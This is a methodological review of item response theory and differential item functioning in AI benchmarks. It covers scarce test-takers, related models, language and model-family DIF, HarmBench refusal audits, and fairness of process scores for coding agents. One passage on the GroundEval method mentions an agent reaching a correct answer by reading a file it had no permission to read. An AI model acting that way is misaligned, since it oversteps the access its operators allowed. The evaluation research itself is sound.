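Item response models estimate each item's difficulty and often its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. These estimates require many test-takers per item, but AI benchmarks usually have many items and few test-takers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how this shortage affects the estimates, using data from up to 192 models. They split the models into random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and estimated the same items again in the other. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the second estimate of these items' discrimination was only 38% of the first.

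Much of the original estimate was due to chance. If the stronger half of a small pool happens to pass an item and the weaker half fails it, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised the share kept to 76%.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmarks under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six real benchmarks. They found that traditional estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) cites their warning that 30 test-takers are too few to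 estimate item parameters well, and follows their advice to simulate data like one's own and check whether the method recovers the values used in the simulation.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) is more optimistic. It recommends considering item response models when many results are missing and tasks vary widely in difficulty, because simple averages failed badly in its simulations. But the study is about how to rank systems. A DIF test depends on how individual items behave, which is harder to estimate than a model's overall ability.

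The problem gets worse when the evaluator divides the models into groups. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit of HarmBench, compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other passed an item, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 34 points, even if all 32 models were independent.

AI models are not independent test-takers, as acknowledged in the audit, because models from one developer share training pipelines. Suppose a pool of 100 models includes 40 fine-tuned versions of one base model. If the base model learned something false, most of the 40 may miss the same question, and an ordinary statistical test will count their answers as 40 separate observations. An evaluator can limit the number of models from each lineage, but the models' public names don't reveal every relationship. Two developers may have trained on the same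 data, or on the outputs of the same third model.

### Repeated runs, prompts and scaffolds

Repeated runs of the same model aren't independent test-takers. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave tests to six chatbots 20 times each and treated the 120 runs as "artificial students". If the correlation between runs of the same chatbot were 0.5, the design effect would be 10.5, so the 120 runs would provide about as much information as 11 independent test-takers. The repeated runs help show how those six chatbots behave, but they reveal little about others.

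One run also does not always show how a model usually works. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave tool-using models each task twice in the same language and compared the sequences of actions. For four models, the average similarity was 0.70, where 1 means identical. It rose only to 0.84 when the researchers turned off random sampling. Evaluators should therefore label the strategy used in each solution rather than assume that a model always uses the same one.

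A prompt can change both how hard a task is and how capable the model is. For example, the instruction "reproduce the bug first" makes a reproduction check easier to pass, but it may also make the model better or worse at repairing bugs. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, treats different prompts as the groups in a DIF analysis, using five models and 6,005 prompt configurations. It separates the general effects of each prompt feature from shifts on particular tasks. Scores depend strongly on the prompt, but only a few tasks have unusual shifts beyond the general effects, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in those tasks.

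Evaluators of agents also have to consider the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and retries. In 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Across all the runs, Bulut attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing of the two. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, although the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

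Strategies can be confounded in the same way. If one scaffold encourages agents to run code first, and only one model uses it, an evaluator can't tell whether a low process score comes from the strategy, the scaffold or the model. Running several models in the same scaffolds would help, but a scaffold may still suit one model better than another. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in one company's agent software, where it solved 53% of tasks. GPT-4o solved only 26% with the same software, but 38–39% in two other scaffolds.

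### DIF between languages

In November 2026, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested whether benchmark questions keep their relative difficulty when translated (*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*). They gave 102 models MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems in 11 languages, and gave 103 models multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

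The researchers fitted a Rasch model in each language and used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. They then tested the other items for DIF relative to English.

| Benchmark | Tested items flagged, average | Range across languages | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

A shift of 1.14 would lower a 50% chance of a right answer to 24%. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

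These percentages leave out the anchors, which the researchers chose for their stability. If every anchor is fair, the flagged items make up about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all Global MMLU items. The significance tests also treat the models as independent, so the rates may be too high if many models are related. Still, the shifts are large, and they differ from item to item. A flagged item may be poorly translated, or it may concern something the models rarely saw in that language during training.

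### DIF between model families

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies how DIF affects leaderboards. It covers models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. To reduce the influence of related models, Zheng and Yang capped the number from each uploader and family, then divided the uploaders into two halves.

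They used models from half of the uploaders to find the items on which the families differed least after adjusting for ability. They kept half of the items in each group of similar topic and difficulty, used these low-DIF items to rank models from the other half of the uploaders, and then swapped the halves. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random item sets of the same length and mix of topics and difficulty.

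The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs from different families switched order. But the results were very different for pairs that started within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs that switched, low-DIF items | Close pairs that switched, random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
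| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Any shorter test will reverse some close pairs, so the random sets serve as a baseline. On WinoGrande, shortening the test accounts for all the reversals, but on the other four benchmarks the low-DIF items reversed 17 to 29 percentage points more close pairs than the random sets did. Family differences explain only part of this excess. On those four benchmarks, the low-DIF items also reversed about 10 percentage points more of the close pairs within the same family, though the excess was larger between families.

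No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items, so the study doesn't show that benchmarks in general favor one family over another, such as Qwen over Llama. It also doesn't show which order is correct for a reversed pair, because items with little DIF are not necessarily better measures of ability. Two AI annotators compared 250 high-DIF items with matched controls without knowing which were which, but no broad type of content explained the differences.

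### Null datasets and false flags

When the usual formulas may be unreliable, a researcher can create datasets that contain no DIF and count the items the method still flags. Zeinfeld and colleagues did this in a comparison of humans and chatbots published in June 2026. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and a 40-question section of a university entrance exam. They matched test-takers on their answers to the other questions and ran both Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression.

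On the chemistry test, logistic regression flagged ten questions. According to two chemistry experts, the chatbots did better than comparable students on questions designed to expose common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms instead of ions. They did worse on questions that required reading diagrams or noticing subtle wording. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each question favored and didn't examine unflagged questions for comparison.

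To find the rate of false flags, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy and preferred logistic regression, but their counts only partly support this. On the chemistry test, Mantel-Haenszel produced 28 false flags in 1,100 statistical tests (2.5%), below the 5% its threshold allows. Logistic regression produced at least 31, mostly on three questions that correlated poorly with the rest of the test. Logistic regression did better on the entrance exam, where it produced no false flags and Mantel-Haenszel produced 67 in 2,000.

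The researchers were also concerned that the two methods disagreed about the real data. A reversed label is a more likely explanation than noise, because all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged across the two tests also appear in the Mantel-Haenszel results, but as favoring the opposite group. For example, the Mantel-Haenszel results list one chemistry question as favoring chatbots, although 92% of students and only 48% of chatbot runs answered it correctly.

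These null datasets also can't show how many false flags come from running the same models repeatedly, because each replacement group had 60 different students, while the real chatbot group was made up of repeated runs of six systems.

The October 2026 HarmBench audit, which covered 81 models and 398 items, used simulation instead. The researchers fitted a statistical model with a single refusal ability and used it to generate 5,000 datasets in which an AI model's developer had no effect. They ran Mantel-Haenszel on every item in each dataset and recorded the largest statistic. The cutoff for a flag was the 95th percentile of these maximums, so if the simulation is realistic, there is only a 5% chance of even one false flag among all the items.

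Thirteen items exceeded the cutoff for DIF in the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models. No items exceeded it in the comparison of closed and open models, even though closed models passed 78% of items on average and open models passed 51%.

The simulation assumes that the models are independent and differ in only one ability. A real dataset can therefore exceed the cutoff because models from different developers respond differently to an item, because related models behave alike, or because refusal involves several abilities. The researchers tested the last possibility by matching models separately on direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which reduced the number of flags from 13 to one.

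That suggests most of the flags came from combining different abilities in one score. But the narrower ability scores come from the same items as the DIF tests, so they can hide real differences between developers. If one developer trained its models to be stricter about every request within a longer scenario, that strictness would count as ability in the score for that category, and the DIF would disappear.

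### One general ability or several

Researchers disagree about whether one ability is enough to explain results on AI benchmarks. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) give a reason to expect that it is. All language models first learn to predict internet text, and the researchers hypothesize that this skill dominates performance on many benchmarks, despite later training. Their method looks for questions on which results don't rise with results on the other questions, and it was good at finding questions that reviewers had identified as flawed.

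*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 AI models and found that benchmarks are more closely related than current reporting assumes. But some items remained related even after accounting for the abilities in the statistical model, which violates a standard assumption of item response models.

The safety data provide stronger evidence against a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation across eight safety benchmarks and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single "safety" score would combine a strength with a weakness. In the HarmBench audit, the best statistical model with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322 on held-out answers, compared with 0.258 for one with three abilities. This is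 probably partly because reproducing copyrighted text depends on what an AI model memorized as well as how readily it refuses. But even without the copyright items, two abilities predicted answers slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293).

The choice of models also affects the result. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate when the difficulties of their items produce enough variation among the test-takers. A pool ranging from tiny models to the best available can therefore seem to show a strong general ability, because the best models beat the tiny ones at nearly everything. Among ten leading models, differences in particular skills may matter more.

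A single scale can be good enough for ranking but inadequate for a DIF test. Ranking uses what most items have in common, while a DIF test uses what remains after that is removed, which includes any second ability. For process scores, it is safer to assume several abilities until the data show otherwise, and to match solutions on each ability that a check depends on.

An apparent extra ability may also be an artifact. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that factor analysis can pick up formatting effects and training-data contamination as well as the abilities a benchmark is meant to measure.

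### A parser that hid a model's work

Mukherjee and colleagues found a clear formatting artifact in their study of tool-using agents. They told models to write each action in a fixed format and used a short text-matching rule to extract the actions. GPT-OSS-120B often named the right kind of action in an ordinary sentence instead, such as "We will use Translate." The rule found no readable action sequence in 76.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, and the model's measured accuracy was below 2%.

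Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised measured accuracy 26-fold. Accuracy among the readable outputs hardly changed, so the model had mostly learned the format rather than become better at the tasks. Unreadable outputs also inflated raw consistency between languages, because the similarity measure gave two empty sequences a perfect 1. As a result, the model with the fewest readable actions had the highest raw consistency.

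A DIF analysis of these data could easily have flagged the items where the model's sentences failed to match the rule, and an analyst might have blamed the model's strategy. The researchers recommend publishing the share of unreadable outputs and excluding models from rankings if that share is above about 20%. An evaluator comparing strategies should calculate the share for each one, because outputs with more prose explanation may be harder to parse.

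### From languages and model families to strategies

These DIF studies compare languages, model families, developers, prompts, or humans and chatbots, but none groups solutions by strategy. They show that DIF can be common in AI evaluation and that the details of the analysis can change the result, but they don't estimate how often process checks treat strategies unequally. The 48.3% for MGSM, for example, concerns how translation changes a question's difficulty, and rubric checks for bug fixes could have a much higher or lower rate.

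The study by Mukherjee and colleagues comes closest, because it measures how much agents' routes differ. With random sampling turned off, four models kept 71–73% of their usual run-to-run similarity when the language of the task changed. Agents often translated a task into English before working on it, so a metric with an English reference trajectory might penalize the extra step. But the study doesn't test whether a metric gives equally good routes the same score.

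Strategies also differ from these other groups because an agent usually chooses its strategy after seeing the task, whereas a researcher can give every model the same question in English and Swahili. If agents read code first mainly on easy bugs, a comparison that ignores the task will confuse the effect of strategy with the effect of difficulty. But one model can use both strategies, and the evaluator can compare its solutions that received the same blind expert grades.

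This lets the evaluator build null datasets that preserve more of the dependence in the real data. Within each combination of task, model and quality band, the evaluator randomly shuffles the strategy labels, recalculates the gap, and repeats the process 1,000 times. Every shuffled dataset keeps the same tasks, models and scores, and loses only the link between strategy and score. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, the result is significant at about the 5% level. The test requires models that use both strategies, and its result applies only to the tasks and models in the data.

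## Deciding whether a gap is bias or a real difference in quality

Suppose that, after every correction, read-first fixes in the 260-fix example still pass the reproduction check about 21 percentage points less often than run-first fixes that blinded experts graded equally good. The evaluator then knows that the check favors run-first fixes, but not whether it should. A reproduction run might have value that the experts' grades left out, such as giving later maintainers a script they can rerun. Exam developers face a similar decision whenever they flag a question.

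### Flagged questions in school tests

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, looked for wording linked to DIF in 42,180 English and mathematics questions for US pupils in grades 3 to 11. For each of eight pairs of groups, they trained language models to predict from a question's text how much it favored one group over the other, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white pupils, for whom there was far less data.

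Words associated with an advantage for girls included "narrator", "summarize" and "inference", while those associated with an advantage for boys included "rounded", "decay" and "nearest". Most of these words come from the reading, writing and mathematics that the tests were meant to cover. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same overall score, which would produce DIF on the writing questions. Deleting those questions would remove a skill the test was meant to measure.

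Questions containing the names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favor white pupils, which is harder to defend because recognizing a name is not a mathematical skill. Maeda and Lu warn that a word associated with differential item functioning (DIF) need not cause it. If one group is better at reading stories, deleting the words "read the following story" would not remove the DIF. The question writers had followed fairness guidelines, so irrelevant content may be more common in an AI rubric that nobody has screened.

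The same thing can happen with a rubric for bug fixes. If read-first agents diagnose bugs better but verify their fixes less well, comparing fixes that have the same overall grade will make fair verification checks look biased against those agents.

### The case for penalizing an unusual route

A company that lets agents change its code unsupervised has reasons to prefer a familiar approach, even when an unusual one produces a sound patch. One sound patch is weak evidence that the next will be sound. Reviewers who know the usual order of work can quickly notice a missing step. An unusual approach may take longer to review, cost more or include less verification, and people know less about how it fails.

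In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. Their reliability score is partly based on how similar an agent's actions were from run to run, so it favors agents that take predictable routes. They argue that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits and change how an agent fails.

But this measure compares an agent with itself, so an agent that always takes the same steps gets a perfect consistency score, even if few other agents take them. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. They suggest that evaluators can leave this measure out for open-ended creative work.

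The statistical argument for marking down unusual runs is harder to answer. If most of them are weak, as most of the lucky passes that Sahoo and colleagues found appear to be, unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign. It therefore makes sense to use it when choosing which runs a person should inspect. But once that person has found the work sound, lowering its score for being unusual would be like taking marks off a correct proof because similar-looking proofs are usually wrong.

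### Measuring the drawbacks directly

An evaluator can measure each practical drawback without asking how common the route is.

| Possible drawback | Direct measure |
|---|---|
| Higher cost | Money, tokens and time per solved task |
| Harder review | Reviewers' time, and the share of deliberately planted faults they catch |
| Weaker verification | Whether the agent ran a check that would have failed if the fix were wrong |
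| Lower reliability | Success on repeated runs, reworded tasks and similar new tasks |

For repeated runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that *k* attempts all succeed. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *m* runs on a task, the estimate is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. An agent that succeeded in 9 of 10 runs has an estimated 70% chance of succeeding three times in a row, while one that succeeded in 8 of 10 has a 47% chance. A user who needs dependable repairs would care about that difference. To find out whether the strategy is responsible, the evaluator should run the same model with both strategies.

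Review time is hard to classify because a solution can take longer to review just because it is unfamiliar. The delay matters to a busy team, but it depends partly on the reviewers and may shrink as they see more solutions of the same kind. It makes more sense to count it as part of that team's workload than to include it in a grade for the soundness of the repair.

### Four questions about a flagged check

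To decide whether a gap is justified, the evaluator can ask:

1. What is the score for, and who will act on it?
2. Which feature of the trajectory lowers it?
3. Does that feature belong to the construct?
4. Within each strategy, does the feature predict a consequence that the score's users care about?

The purpose of a score sometimes determines whether a gap is bias. If an employer requires a fixed procedure and the score measures compliance with it, a lower score for departing from that procedure is justified. If the score is supposed to measure sound repair work, marking a repair down because it lacks a reproduction run needs further justification.

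The feature should be specific enough to evaluate, such as "no test failed before the edit" rather than "unlike the reference". Even a specific feature can have several explanations. In Wallin and Huang's example, a short response time may indicate fluency, guessing or disengagement. Similarly, an agent may skip a test because it has already worked out the result or because it is careless.

Some differences in how agents reach an answer are clearly part of the quality being measured. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a method for checking whether agents use evidence properly. Suppose a user asks whether a company wrote a report after an incident. An agent that answers "no" without searching where the company keeps such reports has guessed, even if the answer is right. An agent can also reach a correct answer by using a file it had no permission to read.

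GroundEval compares an agent's searches and files with a list of required checks and access limits, but doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions. In one case, two AI judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85, while GroundEval gave it zero because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. The list can still favor one strategy, because GroundEval drafts it from a recorded run and may include a search that another agent wouldn't need. A person reviews the draft before use and should remove any such requirement.

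*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long videos, also lowers its process score only for particular faults: production tasks that fail without recovery and claims that the saved files contradict. It records shot plans and reference images but doesn't score them, so an agent that works without them loses no points.

To answer the fourth question, the evaluator needs data on a consequence, such as whether each patch still worked six months later. In this invented example, the check is whether a reproduction run came before the edit.

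| Strategy | Patches that held up, with a reproduction run | Patches that held up, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Run-first | 270 of 300 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Read-first | 90 of 100 (90%) | 267 of 300 (89%) |
| All | 360 of 400 (90%) | 337 of 400 (84%) |

Fixes without a reproduction run do worse in the combined figures, but nearly all of the difference comes from run-first fixes, where a missing reproduction run means that the agent ran code without triggering the bug. Among read-first fixes, the difference is only 1 point, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. A modest effect is still possible, but the evaluator has little reason to mark down a read-first fix for lacking a reproduction run.

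If the reproduction run had predicted success equally well within both strategies, the check would probably be measuring something real that the experts' grades had missed. The evaluator should also compare fixes to the same bugs where possible, since reproduction runs may be more common on easy bugs.

### What a process score adds to the result and the cost

Users of an evaluation usually know the agent's final result and its cost already. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of whether a process score adds information beyond these. It analyzed 1,255 trajectories from 158 tasks in seven Python projects. Three small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, had to write a test that would fail because of a known bug and pass once someone fixed it. The agents could read the code and run their tests on it, but couldn't see the fix.

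Yan and colleagues first ran each finished test on the faulty code, which gave the final status a developer would see. Of these tests, 722 ran and failed, as they should. They then applied a stricter standard that neither the agents nor the judges knew about. Each test had to pass twice with the real fix and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 tests met it.

Five AI judges rated the trajectories on five qualities, such as whether the agent had grounded its work in the code and reproduced the bug. The researchers used the average rating to predict which tests would meet the hidden standard, always in a project that the statistical model had not seen. They measured accuracy with AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used to test AgentLens. Final status and cost alone gave an AUC of 0.826.

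| Judge | AUC of its score alone | AUC added to status and cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 (−0.011 to 0.050) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 (−0.014 to 0.060) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 (−0.006 to 0.065) |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning before it scored | 0.700 | 0.018 (−0.012 to 0.057) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 (0.013 to 0.095) |

Only the largest judge added an amount clearly above zero, and it beat each of the other four on the same trajectories. Gemma-3-27B, a model from another family, added almost the same amount (0.049). TRACE, a published metric that covers efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity, added nothing.

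Yan and colleagues' results are weak evidence that eight simple counters can replace the large judge. The counters include the numbers of file reads, searches and test runs, and whether the agent ever ran its own test. Adding them to the baseline reduced the judge's contribution from 0.050 to 0.020 AUC, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the counters could recover most of that contribution. But the counters raised the baseline's AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. Adding the judge's score then raised it to 0.847, compared with 0.876 when the judge's score was added without the counters. The counters are easy to record, but they may have made the predictions transfer less well to new projects instead of capturing the information in the judge's score.

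A judge's knowledge of the result mattered more. Telling the large judge the final status raised the AUC of its score alone from 0.728 to 0.831. But the score's contribution beyond status and cost rose only from 0.050 to 0.056, so most of the gain was of little use to someone who already knew the status. An evaluator who wants to know what a process score adds should therefore hide the result from the judge. Showing the judge the real fix had no clear effect.

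The process score was most useful when the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, 42.0% of those with above-median process scores met the hidden standard, compared with 17.2% of the rest. The score also added much more for the 4B agent (0.110) than for the 14B agent (0.012), whose visible results were more informative.

These numbers may not apply to current frontier models or to other kinds of work. Two projects supplied 91% of the tests that met the standard, so it's hard to know how well the results would transfer. The study also didn't compare strategies.

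### Adding strategies to the design

Yan and colleagues released all the trajectories, so other researchers could group them by strategy. They could use whether the agent ever ran its own test, which one of the counters already records, but an agent that never did may just have been careless. It would be better to group the trajectories by whether the agent first ran a test before or after reading the relevant code, which the full records should show.

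A researcher could then repeat the main analysis within each group. If the process score predicted which run-first tests met the hidden standard, but not which read-first tests did, a low score would be a useful warning only for run-first work. To check for unequal scoring, the researcher should compare process scores across strategies among tests that met the standard. Comparing success rates across strategies among tests with equal scores can make a fair score look biased.

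A gap among the successful tests could still reflect a real difference in quality, because the hidden standard is yes-or-no and two tests that meet it can differ in clarity or in the resources they use. A researcher would need to compare those qualities before calling the gap bias. The existing data probably contain too few examples of an unusual strategy to make that comparison. A strategy that accounted for a tenth of the successful tests would appear in only about 21 of them.

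### A successful run that scored 0.38

In *ClawTrack* (2026), Wu, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that got a perfect score for its result and 0.38 for its process. It spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before finding the answer. ClawTrack contains 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law and travel. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rates four qualities of every turn from 0 to 1, and the score for the turn is

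goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

The process score is the average over all turns. A run passes only if its process score is at least 0.60 and its task score is at least 0.75.

Detours greatly lower a run's score under this formula. In a six-turn example, the turn spent on one irrelevant page scored 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.066, which lowered the run's average from 0.78 to 0.66. A second page like it would have lowered the average to 0.58, and the run would have failed despite its perfect task score.

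Wu and colleagues consider the 0.38 run a lucky pass because the agent repeated aimless searches instead of refining its strategy. They may well be right, but the evidence needed depends on what the low score is supposed to mean. If it means the agent wasted resources, the evaluator can measure the tokens and time spent on the eight turns. If it means the agent would probably fail next time, the evaluator should run the same model on the task perhaps 20 more times and see how often it succeeds.

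ClawTrack already includes three attempts at each task. Researchers could take the successful attempts and test whether a low process score predicts failure in the same model's other two attempts. They would need to judge success and failure by task score alone, because the benchmark's own consistency measure counts an attempt as a pass only if its process score is at least 0.60.

The searches may also look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. To test this, reviewers who don't know the answer could read only the first part of the run, through turn 4, and decide whether the next searches were reasonable. ClawTrack partly protects against hindsight by showing its judge only the conversation up to the current turn. But the language model that wrote most of the rubrics had access to the reference solutions.

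Those rubrics can also favor a particular way of working. In a task with three data files, an agent that reads them in one call can get top marks for efficiency, while one that reads them over three turns gets 0.4 to 0.6. That gap is reasonable if extra turns are costly, but the number of calls is mostly irrelevant if the score is supposed to show sound reasoning.

Wu and colleagues report that the judge's ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of human experts on 50 turns. The experts used the same rubrics, so this agreement shows that the judge applies them much as people do. It can't show whether the rubrics reward the right things.

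### Evidence from training

A real difference in quality can also affect how useful a trajectory is for training other models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,000 successful trajectories with high process scores, and compared them with models trained on 5,000 successful trajectories chosen at random. The high-scoring trajectories raised the average task score by 0.08 to 0.09 more than the random ones did. This is better evidence than a higher process score would be, because the task score doesn't include the process rating. But several models produced the trajectories, so the filter may partly have selected trajectories from the best teacher model.

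Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* by using successful coding runs from a single teacher. Their score combines seven measures taken from the log of each run, such as whether the agent narrowed its search and changed its approach after errors. They trained the same model on 1,024 high-scoring, randomly chosen or low-scoring runs, and the resulting models solved 27.6%, 24.8% and 21.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This order supports the score, but they trained each version only once. With 500 test tasks, the difference between the models trained on high-scoring and randomly chosen runs is only about one standard error.

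These results also don't show that the score is fair to different strategies. Obvious faults, such as repeating a failing command, appeared in 64.3% of the low-scoring runs and 1.0% of the high-scoring ones, so the experiment partly compared messy work with clean work. On one component, an agent gets full marks if it makes its first successful edit between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. An agent that reads until the 70% point gets 0.61 on that component, although the component counts for only 5% of the total score.

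Li and colleagues checked whether their measures would select only one kind of behavior. One candidate measure predicted success slightly better than chance and had little relation to run length. But when they included it in the score, 99.9% of the roughly 1,000 top runs shared a single behavior pattern. They dropped the measure, even though it had met their numerical criteria.

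## Correcting a metric and checking the correction

Li and colleagues dropped their measure because it rewarded a single pattern of behavior. Dropping a biased check is the simplest repair, but it also discards whatever the check measured correctly. In the invented six-month data above, run-first patches held up 90% of the time with a reproduction run and 70% without one. An evaluator who deleted the reproduction check could no longer tell which run-first patches were more likely to fail. The other repairs keep more of the information but have different drawbacks.

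| Repair | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the check | The check has little to do with the score's purpose | Loses any real information the check carried |
| Rewrite it around its purpose | The check names one way of meeting a sound requirement | Scoring needs more judgment and may admit bad work |
| Add reference solutions | A few routes cover most sound work | Someone has to find them, and a new route still scores low |
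| Compare dependencies instead of order | Agents take the same steps in different orders | Gives little credit for different steps |
| Score without references | Sound routes are too varied to list | The score depends on a judge's idea of good work |
| Adjust scores by strategy | The evaluator can't change the check | Needs strategy labels and can erase real differences |

### Rewriting a check

VR-Bench, which tests whether video models can solve mazes, has one official measure that is too lenient and another that is too strict. According to *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026), the lenient one checks only whether the video ends near the goal, so it accepts routes that go through walls. By this measure, 75.0% of a set of Sora-2 videos succeeded, although only 23.6% followed a valid route. The strict one compares each video with a single reference recording and tolerates a deviation of 1% of the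 frame's width. Only 3.7% of the researchers' own optimal solutions passed it.

The researchers instead defined a good maze solution as a route that starts at the agent, reaches the goal without entering a wall or trap, and is as short as possible. This rule accepts any shortest path, even one that differs from the reference. It accepted every reference video, which is a sensible first test, though reference solutions are also the easiest valid solutions to accept.

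The reproduction check for bug fixes is meant to ensure that an agent knows the cause of a bug before changing the code. Suppose the evaluator rewrites it as "had adequate evidence of the cause before editing". Adequate evidence could be a run that triggers the bug, an existing test that fails because of it, or a written trace of the code that identifies the faulty line and explains the reported behavior. Under the new wording, the run-first results for the 260 fixes stay the same, but 21 more read-first fixes pass.

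| Quality band | Run-first, both checks | Read-first, old check | Read-first, new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Good | 36 of 60 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Excellent | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| All | 93 of 150 (62.0%) | 52 of 110 (47.3%) | 73 of 110 (66.4%) |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio falls from 3.00 to

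*α* = (2.80 + 6.12 + 2.70) / (2.80 + 5.52 + 2.20) = 11.62 / 10.52 = 1.10

and the matched gap falls from 20.9 points to 1.8. Read-first fixes now pass more often overall, which makes sense because more of them were excellent.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the new check is fair. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.61 to 1.99, and the interval for the matched gap runs from about −8 to 12 points, so the check would fail an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the fixes as independent. The evaluator also wrote the new wording after reading failures among these same 260 fixes, so it may suit them better than others. Confirming the result would require new tasks with new expert grades.

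### What the new check lets through

Suppose the evaluator also has 60 known-bad runs, in which experts agreed that the agent edited the code without understanding the bug. The old check accepts 6 of them (10%), and the new one accepts those 6 and 3 more (15%). With so few runs, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percentage points.

Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common bad runs are. Suppose a fifth of sound runs are read-first. If 900 of 1,000 runs are sound, the new check passes about 34 more sound runs and 5 more bad ones. If only 500 are sound, it passes about 19 more sound runs and 25 more bad ones. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A company that automatically installs every patch that passes might reject the new check even in the first case, while a researcher comparing models might accept it.

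Before deciding, the evaluator should read the three newly accepted runs. Each may contain a confident explanation that doesn't mention a specific line of code. Requiring the line and an input that triggers the bug might exclude these runs, but the evaluator would need to check that the stricter wording doesn't also reject any of the 21 sound fixes.

Counting bad runs separately for each strategy is also useful, because invariance applies to bad work as well as good. If only 20 of the 60 bad runs were read-first, and all three newly accepted bad runs were among them, the acceptance rate for bad read-first runs would have risen by 15 percentage points. The new check might then be too lenient on read-first work.

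### Limited process credit in ClawProBench

Another option is to keep a process score but limit how much it can cost an agent. Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, does this for 102 tasks that involve files, messages, web browsing and other everyday computer work. The score for one attempt is

safety × (0.65 × correctness + 0.35 × process) × (1 − excess calls)

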